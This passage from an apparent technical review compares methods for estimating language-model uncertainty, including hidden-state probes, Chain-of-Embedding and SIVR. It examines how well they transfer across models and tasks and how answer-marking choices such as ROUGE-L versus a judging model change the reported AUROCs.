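The full probe beat maximum probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set, and lost by at most 0.2 points in the other four. Path features alone beat it in 35. The full probe's gains tended to be larger where maximum probability did worse (rank correlation 0.78). In the five combinations where maximum probability had an AURC above 40, the probe lowered it by 11 to 22 points. Some of this correlation arises because a low AURC leaves less room for improvement, as an AURC of 3.5 can fall by at most 3.5 points.

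Eusebi and colleagues treat the probe on full hidden states, a more flexible classifier, as a ceiling. The path probe came within a point of it, or did better, in 24 combinations. On HaluSum the path probe was far behind, so the path features discard much of what a trained probe can extract there from the full hidden states.

### Right and wrong answers at the same confidence

The most direct test is to compare the hidden states of answers with the same maximum probability. Eusebi and colleagues show a right and a wrong answer by Qwen2.5-14B to MMLU questions, both with a maximum probability of about 0.97. In the first 30% of the layers, the wrong answer's path pointed strongly towards its endpoint, while the right answer's path did not. The wrong answer's path made most of its movement late and was unusually straight in the second half of the layers. The right answer's path covered more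 of its distance in the first half.

This is only one pair of answers, and almost any two answers would differ in some of their hundreds of feature values. A broader analysis by Eusebi and colleagues is more convincing. They grouped answers by maximum probability and computed the AUROC within each group. Maximum probability scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 outside the most confident group, partly because its values hardly vary within a group. The probe did better in nearly every group, which is good evidence that the path contains information about correctness that maximum probability lacks.

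They also matched 100 pairs of confident answers from Llama-3.2-3B whose maximum probabilities differed by at most 0.02, but they chose pairs that the probe had already separated correctly by the widest margins. The pairs therefore show where the probe's signal comes from, mainly unusually large updates in the second half of the network, but not how often the probe succeeds.

These results don't suggest a general rule linking path geometry to correctness. In the MMLU pair, the wrong answer had the straighter path and aligned early with its endpoint. In the weights learned for the same model on HaluSum, straighter paths and alignment with the endpoint by the middle layers are associated with right answers. The paper describes HaluSum errors as "premature commitment", which is hard to reconcile with those weights. On CosmosQA the weights are smaller, and the strongest one links errors to sideways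 movement in the middle layers.

### What the marked answers contribute

Like other trained detectors, the path probe was trained on labelled answers, whereas maximum probability used none. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the probabilities of all four options, but Eusebi and colleagues did not test one.

Suppose the right answers to 100 questions are spread evenly over A to D, but a model chooses A for 40 of them. At most 25 of those choices can be right, so at least 15 of the 40 (37.5%) are wrong, however confident the model is. A classifier trained on the four probabilities could learn to give A answers lower confidence. A classifier trained on the path of hidden states might learn the same bias if the choice of letter affects the path.

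If a classifier trained on the four option probabilities matched the path probe, the probe's gain would come from training on marked answers, not from the layers. If the classifier did clearly worse, the path would contain information that the option probabilities lack. A classifier trained on several hundred logits would be an even stricter test.

*Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* comes closest to this control. It trains one random forest on summaries of the token probabilities and entropies, and another on the same summaries plus hidden states. The table gives the AUROCs on MMLU.

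| Model | Maximum probability, untrained | Trained on output summaries | Trained on output summaries and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.712 | 0.776 | 0.833 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.830 |

Hidden states also helped in all nine combinations on trivia, reading comprehension and translation. Across the twelve results, the improvement ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. This supports the claim that hidden states contain useful extra information, but the comparison was with summaries of the output, which hold much less information than the full distribution.

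The extra information in hidden states is not necessarily about the answering model's uncertainty. On TriviaQA answers written by LLaMA2-7B, a classifier that used Gemma-7B's hidden states scored 0.925, while one that used LLaMA2-7B's scored 0.897. Gemma-7B processed only the question and the answer, so its hidden states could hold information about how hard the question was or whether the answer looked true, but not about what had happened inside LLaMA2-7B.

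Hidden states can lose much of their advantage when there are no answers labeled correct or incorrect to train on. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.953 for a trained probe on Qwen2.5-3B. An unsupervised method applied to the same hidden states reached 0.718, not far above the 0.676 for sequence log-probability.

Question difficulty is another possible explanation for a probe's success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares hidden-state probes with classifiers that use only features of the prompt, such as its wording and category. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the variation between test splits. They did 7.4 points better than the prompt's wording at predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer. The paper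 argues that hidden states must encode a refusal because the model itself produces it, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

*Inside-Out* (2025) gives stronger evidence that hidden states hold extra information, because it compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the result. In all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, a probe trained on hidden states ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any output-based score did. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, where P(True) came much closer to the probe. However, the probe had an advantage over the output-based scores because it was trained for the task.

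### Errors made with high confidence

Extra information would be most valuable when a model is confidently wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make confident errors on questions they can answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, then made harmless changes to the prompt and collected the resulting wrong answers. They counted an error as confident if its score passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

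Between 9% and 43% of the models' errors on questions they could answer were confident, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. For the base Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the share was 40% when certainty was measured by the probability of the first token and 20% when it was measured by semantic entropy.

Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its errors. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Greater size didn't reduce this confidence in Gemma-2, where the 27B model was at least as confident in its errors as the 9B model.

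Simhi and colleagues then tested methods that withhold doubtful answers. Methods based on sampling or predictive entropy did well overall but much worse on confident errors, while a linear probe on the fifteenth layer did only slightly worse on them. The comparison favours the probe because the confident errors were selected for their low uncertainty scores, which puts methods that use similar scores at a disadvantage. The results still show that internal signals can help detect some errors that certainty scores miss, although many confident errors still got through.

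*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. As Qwen and Llama models grew to 70 billion parameters or more, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets, with probes trained and tested on the same set.

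| Score | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors in a way that guarantees semantic entropy fails on them. The drop in token probability is more informative, because they did not use token probability to select the errors. The probe remains useful on these errors, although part of its lead again comes from training.

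Adding a second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-72B processed answers written by Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave the smaller model's hidden states a weight of zero. At least some information about correctness therefore seems hard or impossible to get from the answering model.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) attributes many confident errors to associations the model has learned with the subject of the prompt. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates the two names. The same association leads it to the right answer about where he studied. Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated with the subject if blocking attention from the subject's name changed the output more than it did on average for right answers. The table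 gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

| Signal | Other errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Some of the similarity between associated errors and right answers comes from their selection method. Even so, the trained probe's score of 0.69 suggests that hidden states contain some information about correctness where token probability has none.

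Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in this test. They were 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular ones, so a detector tested mainly on obscure facts could do much worse on the subjects people usually ask about.

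## Whether the internal signals carry over to other models and tasks

A fixed formula such as CoE doesn't need answers marked right or wrong, so in principle it should work on any model and any question. A trained probe learns from one model's answers to particular questions, so there is no strong reason to expect it to work elsewhere. In an early comparison on one model, CoE kept working on tasks where two trained detectors did no better than guessing. In a later re-test on other models, however, both CoE scores predicted correctness worse than maximum probability did. Trained detectors also lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, and in one test they did worse than plain token entropy.

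### Two trained detectors outside their training data

Wang and colleagues compared CoE with two detectors of factual errors, ITI and MIND. ITI was trained on attention activations from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. MIND was trained on hallucinated text about Wikipedia topics. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3-8B. AUROCs in this section are out of 100 unless written as decimals.

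| Detector | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 83.5 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| MIND | 74.5 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 44.0 |
| CoE-R | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| CoE-C | 74.7 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 60.5 |

ITI scored highest on TruthfulQA, the dataset it was trained on. On the mathematics and theorem questions, both trained detectors scored between 44 and 51, while the CoE scores were between 60 and 75.

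This is a hard test for the trained detectors, because making an algebra mistake is very different from repeating a myth. It is also weaker evidence for CoE in particular than it seems, because token entropy, which needs no training either, averaged 60.2 on GSM8K and MATH with the same model, behind CoE but ahead of ITI and MIND. The comparison also used only one model. The case for a fixed formula would have looked much weaker on Qwen1.5-7B, where CoE-R scored 38.4 in mathematics.

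### A re-test on newer models

Srey and colleagues used CoE as one of the baselines for SIVR. The table shows AUROCs averaged over their twelve datasets for four of their five models.

| Model | Maximum probability | Token entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0 | 67.6 | 54.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 67.0 | 47.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 67.7 | 50.8 | 58.5 |
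| Qwen3-14B | 71.8 | 72.3 | 56.4 | 57.7 |

CoE-C trailed maximum probability by 5 to 14 points. In the original experiments it had led by about 9.

CoE-C outperformed entropy on some datasets. With Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 75.1 on the science questions in SciQ, compared with 72.9 for token entropy. With Qwen3-4B, it scored slightly higher than entropy on medical exam questions. But without answers marked right or wrong, a user cannot tell on which datasets CoE-C will do better.

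### What a score below 50 means

On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, CoE-R scored 37.8, so when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, it gave the wrong one higher confidence about 62% of the time. Reversing the score would have helped, as with Qwen1.5-7B in mathematics, but someone would have needed answers already marked right or wrong to know that.

CoE-R subtracts the angle from the step length, so it can fail when right answers have larger angles than wrong ones. Suppose the scaled step length averages 0.30 for right answers and 0.28 for wrong ones. If the scaled angles average 0.10 for right answers and 0.14 for wrong ones, CoE-R is 0.20 for right answers and 0.14 for wrong ones, as intended. If the angles are swapped, CoE-R is 0.16 for right answers and 0.18 for wrong ones, so the wrong answers look more reliable even though right answers still have the longer steps.

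In the re-test, the direction changed between models and between tasks, as these CoE-R results show:

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 65.4 | 32.3 | 27.2 |
| TriviaQA | 53.5 | 37.8 | 27.6 |
| Facts (true or false statements) | 71.0 | 29.1 | 59.6 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in four languages) | 54.8 | 66.1 | 58.1 |

Even two Llama models of different sizes gave opposite results on SciQ and Facts. Reversing the score for a whole model would not fix this, because on Llama-3.1-8B it would improve results on SciQ but worsen them on MGSM.

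Reversals explain only part of the gap between CoE-R and token entropy. Choosing the better direction for each of the twelve datasets would have raised CoE-R's average on Llama-3.1-8B by 10 points to 57.6, still 9 points below token entropy. On about half of the datasets, the signal was close to useless in either direction.

### Different paths with the same score

The right and wrong answers that Srey and colleagues plotted could follow different paths and still get identical CoE-C scores because CoE-C adds up the steps without regard to their order or where in the space they occur. For example, if all the angles are the same, steps of length 1, 1 and 4 average 2, as do steps of length 4, 1 and 1 (before any scaling by the distance between the endpoints). But the model makes its largest change late in the first path and early in the second. Eusebi and colleagues found this kind of difference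 in timing between a right and a wrong answer to MMLU questions. Srey and colleagues plotted only two pairs, too few to show how often such ties matter.

Srey and colleagues trained a logistic regression on step length and angle. The sign and weight of each feature are fitted separately for each dataset, so a reversed pattern does not hurt the classifier. Some improvement over the fixed scores was therefore almost inevitable wherever CoE had scored below 50. The result still supports their view that the fixed formula wastes information, but their plots show right and wrong answers overlapping heavily on both features, which limits how well any classifier can use those features to separate them.

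A different fixed formula might transfer better. Srey and colleagues computed generalised variance and circular variance from a response's average hidden states, without training a classifier. Both measures did better than the CoE scores on average, and neither failed as badly as CoE-C did with a Qwen model on SciQ.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies have no model in common. Wang and colleagues used Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Mistral models, and the re-test used later releases. The tasks also differ. In the original experiments, the models always wrote out their reasoning, but the re-test's prompts for TriviaQA and SciQ asked for only the final answer.

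| Model | Task | Maximum probability | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | short answers (two sets) | 74.2 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
| | questions with written reasoning (five sets) | 57.6 | 52.6 | 55.8 |
| | true or false judgements (five sets) | 71.3 | 53.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | short answers (two sets) | 77.5 | 35.0 | 67.4 |
| | questions with written reasoning (five sets) | 59.1 | 54.0 | 56.8 |
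| | true or false judgements (five sets) | 66.6 | 45.4 | 53.5 |

Maximum probability is well suited to short answers, because they contain no reasoning text to mask the model's uncertainty about the fact. CoE probably isn't, because an average over three or four tokens depends heavily on which words they are. On the questions with written reasoning, maximum probability led CoE-C by only about 2 points. The choice of tasks therefore explains much of why CoE-C trailed in the re-test, but not why it lost its original lead.

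Both studies marked multiple-choice questions by checking whether the final answer matched exactly, and they differed only in how they marked short answers. Srey and colleagues marked short answers by word overlap with the reference, using a strict threshold of 0.7, which could reject "The Danube River" when the reference answer is "Danube".

MMLU allows the closest comparison, because the prompts were practically the same. The table compares Llama-3-8B in the original study with Llama-3.1-8B in the re-test.

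| Score on MMLU | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| CoE-R | 64.2 | 48.3 |
| CoE-C | 62.5 | 50.5 |

Maximum probability was equally uninformative in both studies, but CoE worked in only one of them. Answer length and marking don't easily explain this difference, and drops of 12 to 16 points are too large to be sampling noise. On MATH, CoE-C fell only from 75.0 to 70.9, while CoE-R fell from 75.2 to 53.4.

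The remaining possible explanations are the model release and the code. If the small change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 can erase the signal, CoE needs testing on marked answers before it is used with a new model. If the code is responsible, for example because the two versions of CoE-C scale step length differently, CoE is more sensitive to implementation than one would expect from its simple formulas. Running both implementations on the same responses would show whether the code is responsible. The comparison by Xing and colleagues can't show this because it reuses the original figures for CoE.

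### Probes on one task and then another

Trained probes should be tested the same way. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. They took the hidden state at the end of the answer from three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and had a language model grade the answers.

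Probes transferred fairly well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts. They transferred poorly to and from biology questions and arithmetic. This could explain why Azaria and Mitchell's probe worked on unseen topics, since their data consisted of short factual statements about cities, animals and other subjects.

More varied training didn't solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A more flexible detector, which sends each answer to some of 16 small networks, did no better than the linear probe. It still fell short when the researchers tuned its settings on the test task, which a real user couldn't do.

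A probe trained on all seven datasets together performed almost as well as the separate probes for each dataset. One probe can therefore cover several tasks if graded answers are available for each.

### Are the directions really orthogonal?

Azizian and colleagues explain the failures geometrically. A linear probe's weight vector is the direction along which it separates right from wrong answers. They measured the cosine between the weight vectors of different probes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Most cosines were below 0.5, but the cosine between the TriviaQA and NQ probes was above 0.7. Probes tended to transfer better between pairs with higher cosines (a correlation of 0.59).

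"Orthogonal" is too strong a word here. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 indicates considerable shared structure. Comparing weight vectors can also exaggerate the differences between probes. Many dimensions of a hidden state vary together, so two probes can weight different dimensions and still make similar predictions. The same problem affects another of their tests, in which probes restricted to a few dimensions used mostly different ones for different tasks.

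Their best evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on cosines. They used labelled answers from the target task to find the best weighted combination of the six probes trained on the other tasks. This combination still performed worse than a probe trained freely on the target task, so some of that task's signal must lie outside what the six probes had learned.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, avoid fitted weights altogether. For each of about fifty questions, they subtract the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the right one, and then average the differences:

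$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde h(Q_i, A_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\tilde h(Q_i, w_{ik})\right)$$

Here $\tilde h$ is a hidden state scaled to length 1, $A_i^{+}$ is the right answer to question $Q_i$, and $w_{ik}$ are that question's $K_i$ wrong answers. A new answer gets a higher score the further its hidden state lies in the direction of $d$.

They computed this direction for science questions (ARC-Challenge), biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. The next table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they used the ARC direction to choose among the options on other tasks instead of choosing the option with the highest average token log-probability.

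| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible sentence endings) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The pattern resembles the one Azizian and colleagues found, with good transfer between factual tasks and poor transfer elsewhere. But it doesn't fit the geometric explanation well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction raised accuracy in biology by 20 points even though its cosine with the biology direction was below 0.16. Noise is one likely reason, because MMLU supplied only 10 to 30 examples per subject, and a noisy estimate of a direction will have a low cosine with almost any other direction.

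The direction also failed on free text. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the failure to the change from short options to full sentences. That is plausible, but the test changed the questions as well as the format, so it can't separate their effects.

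### Stricter thresholds on an unseen task

If a probe is less reliable on a new task, a cautious user might require a higher confidence score before accepting an answer. Azizian and colleagues tried this with conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using the scores of known wrong answers. To accept at most 30% of wrong answers, for example, it sets the threshold so that about 30% of the known wrong answers score above it. This limit is guaranteed only if new wrong answers resemble the known ones, which is doubtful on an unseen task.

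| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, multi-task version | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met the 30% target on average but missed it by a wide margin in some cases. The multi-task version was much safer, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers. All three thresholds accepted a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, so the probes kept some useful signal on average.

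### SIVR on unseen tasks

Srey and colleagues designed SIVR partly to transfer better than probes on raw hidden states. They trained classifiers on one question-answering set and tested them on the others, using Ministral-8B. The table compares their average AUROCs with those of classifiers trained on the test task.

| Features | Trained on the same task | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
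| Ten principal components of the hidden states | 71.2 | 49.4 |
| Two variances and token entropy | 72.7 | 60.6 |
| SIVR (all of these features) | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 64.4 | 64.4 |

On unseen tasks, a classifier given only the hidden states did no better than guessing. One given the variances and entropy did much better, as Srey and colleagues had predicted. Adding hidden states to those features helped slightly on the familiar task but hurt on unseen ones, probably because the classifier learned patterns specific to the training questions.

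The last row shows that token entropy, which needs no training, beat every classifier trained on a different task, including SIVR, when averaged over the same seven sets. Two of those classifiers used token entropy as an input, so after training on one task they did worse on another than that input did alone. Training on several tasks might reduce this problem, but the results of Azizian and colleagues suggest that it wouldn't remove it.

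Moving a detector to another model is harder still. A probe on raw hidden states can't be reused directly, because each model arranges its hidden states differently and often has a different number of dimensions. SIVR's variances and entropy give the same three measures per token in any model, so a classifier that used only those could in principle work across models. Srey and colleagues tested transfer between tasks but not between models.

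### Structural Confidence

In *Trust in One Round*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a different approach, Structural Confidence, to carry a detector over to a new model. GPT-4o's hidden states are private, so to score its answers they had BERT, a much smaller model, read each question and answer. They describe the path of BERT's last-layer hidden states from token to token with 70 numbers, which measure how smoothly the path changes, how long its steps are, and how widely its points spread. A classifier trained on marked answers turns these numbers into a confidence score.

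Because the hidden states come from BERT, the method can only learn how BERT's representations of right and wrong answers tend to differ. It can't detect GPT-4o's own uncertainty. The table shows AUROCs for FEVER (general claims), SciFact (scientific claims) and WikiBio (generated biographies).

| Score | FEVER | SciFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path features alone | 0.573 | 0.460 | 0.543 |
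| Sentence embedding alone | 0.682 | 0.255 | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.686 |
| Average log-probability from an open model | 0.438 | 0.505 | 0.485 |

Adding the path features to the sentence embedding barely improves results on FEVER and WikiBio. On SciFact, all three trained scores are worse than guessing, even though their classifiers learned from SciFact's training data. An AUROC of 0.255 is so far below 0.5 that probably either the training and test answers differ systematically or the labels contain a mistake.

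Yang and colleagues also trained one classifier on all three datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, which was not in the training data. They report that accuracy fell only slightly with the path features and much more with the sentence embedding. But the path features scored only 0.46 to 0.57 to begin with, so their small drop is weak evidence that they capture something general about correctness.

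## Whether the reported gains survive fairer marking of answers

Computing an AUROC requires knowing which answers are right. Researchers rarely check thousands of answers by hand, so they use a correctness function, which automatically compares each answer with a reference. Its mistakes can change which uncertainty score ranks highest. In one study, EigenScore beat semantic entropy when word overlap determined correctness, but lost to it when a judging model did. Trained probes still outperformed untrained scores in a benchmark that used a judging model throughout. Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) was less affected by this problem because its original tests required exact matches, but response length could still explain part of its success.

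### Four ways to mark an answer

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference. This works for option letters and numbers but is too strict for sentences.

Word-overlap measures compare the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. The most common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the model's answer gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer counts as right if its score is above a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

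Embedding similarity uses a small language model to turn the answer and the reference into vectors, then compares the vectors, again with a threshold. A judging model instead takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and labels the answer right or wrong.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of how marking answers by word overlap can fail. The table adds the examples' ROUGE-L F1 scores and the resulting marks at a threshold of 0.3.

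| Reference | Model's answer | Actually | F1 | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | right | 0.15 | wrong |
| Relief | Elevation | right | 0 | wrong |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | wrong | 0.50 | right |

The first kind of mistake is the most common. If the reference is one word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, the F1 score is $2/(n+1)$. At a threshold of 0.3, every answer of six or more words therefore fails, even if it is correct.

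Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but an answer that lists several guesses gets full marks if one of them is right. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the usual implementations of two other overlap measures return zero for short texts, ROUGE-2 when either text has fewer than two words and BLEU when either has fewer than four. A correct one-word answer therefore scores zero on both, and most references in these datasets are only one or two words long.

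### How length can produce a false AUROC

Suppose a model answers eight questions whose reference answers are each one word long. Four of the model's answers have two words and four have twelve. In each group two answers are right and two are wrong, so length is unrelated to correctness. One uncertainty score is the number of words in the answer. Another is perfect, assigning 0.1 to every right answer and 0.9 to every wrong one.

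| Uncertainty score | AUROC with true marks | AUROC with word-overlap marks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Marking by word overlap counts the two long correct answers as wrong. That leaves two answers marked right, both short, and six marked wrong, four of them long. Of the twelve pairs of one answer marked right and one marked wrong, the word count orders eight as expected and ties on four, which gives 10/12 with half credit for ties. The perfect score does no better than the useless word count. It also gets 10/12, because it correctly gives the two long correct answers the same low uncertainty as the two short correct ones.

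Marking errors do much less harm when they are unrelated to the score. Santilli and colleagues derive a formula for this case, which simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

where $a$ is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both scores look worse than they are, but their order doesn't change.

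In the example with eight answers, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2/3. The formula gives the correct value of 0.83 for the perfect score. For the word count, it gives 0.50 instead of the measured 0.83 because the marking errors fall on the long answers.

Sequence probability shares this bias because it shrinks with every added token. Length is only one possible cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference.

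### What happened when only the marking changed

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each and four question-answering datasets. They compared seven correctness functions on the same answers and uncertainty scores. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which made the answers much longer than most reference answers.

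The ranking of the methods depended on how answers were marked. Answer length alone was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when models judged them. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also moved a great deal in the ranking.

Four people checked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to test which automatic marking methods were reliable. Two model-based judges agreed best with people: a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency. ROUGE-L recall came next when a correct answer had to contain every word of the reference. The ranking of uncertainty methods was fairly stable across these three. For ROUGE-L F1 and one of the embedding measures, agreement with people depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

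This is good evidence for preferring a judge on short factual questions. But if the same model both judges the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its mistakes can affect both the judgments and the scores, which inflates the AUROC. Similarly, trained probes can learn the mistakes of a correctness function that marks both their training and test answers.

### Perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore under a judge

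Janiak and colleagues compared marks from ROUGE-L F1, at a threshold of 0.3, with marks from GPT-4o-mini. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three datasets for prompts without example answers.

| Score | Llama, overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, overlap | Mistral, judge |
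|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |

When answers were marked by word overlap, answer length outperformed every real uncertainty score on both models. Semantic entropy did best on both when the judge marked the answers, and EigenScore fell from slightly ahead of semantic entropy to clearly behind it. This drop fits EigenScore's strong correlation with length (0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy).

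This casts doubt on EigenScore's original gains, which were measured by marking answers by embedding similarity and were largest where the references were longer. Some of those gains might remain if a judge marked the answers, but we can't tell from the published numbers how much of them came from length.

Marking answers by word overlap can fail badly. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. ROUGE-L must therefore have rejected at least 80% of the answers that the judge accepted.

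The paper's headline figure, a drop of 45.9%, comes from perplexity on those same answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calculates this percentage by dividing the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual for a drop, gives 31%. That is still large, but it is the largest drop among the published uncertainty scores, and perplexity's average on Llama barely changed.

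Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen because the judge and ROUGE-L conflicted on them. Agreement with people was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The gap would be smaller on a random sample because it would include answers on which the two methods agreed.

#### Shorter answers and a remaining effect of length

Adding five example answers to the prompt made the models' answers more like the references. ROUGE-L and the judge then gave similar accuracies for Llama on NQ-Open (28.1% and 29.2%), and perplexity's average AUROC on Llama was nearly the same under both. With the judge, perplexity was slightly better than semantic entropy on Llama (0.784 against 0.773), but semantic entropy was still clearly better on Mistral (0.732 against 0.635). Semantic entropy's advantage over perplexity therefore holds under fairer marking on Mistral but depends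 on the prompt on Llama.

Answer length also remained somewhat useful. With example answers and the judge, it scored 0.671 on Llama and 0.693 on Mistral, where it matched EigenScore and beat perplexity. Wrong answers really were longer on average. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others.

This result seems to conflict with that of Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last when judges marked the answers. The prompts may explain the difference. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so a long reply could mean that the model had no short answer to give. Length is a weaker sign of this when the prompt asks for a full sentence.

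#### Scores that may have been reversed

Janiak and colleagues report 216 AUROCs for individual datasets. Many are close to 0.5 but none is below it, although some weak scores should have fallen below by chance. The analysis probably treated either high or low values of each score as the sign of a wrong answer, depending on which worked better. A user without marked answers couldn't make that choice.

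On Mistral, perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with answer length, so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity. Because overlap marking fails long answers, perplexity should have done worse than guessing under overlap marking, yet its reported average is 0.737. If the analysis reversed the score, the 0.570 under the judge may also be partly a reversed result, and perplexity used in the normal way could be worse than guessing on this model.

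### Choosing the marks that suit a method

A researcher who can choose among many correctness functions can pick the one that makes a new method look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a method can gain this way by repeating their top-three count with whichever correctness function and threshold gave each method its best result. The table compares this with the original count, which used an average over several judges.

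| Method | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| SentenceSAR | 44% | 56% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| EigenScore | 13% | 25% |

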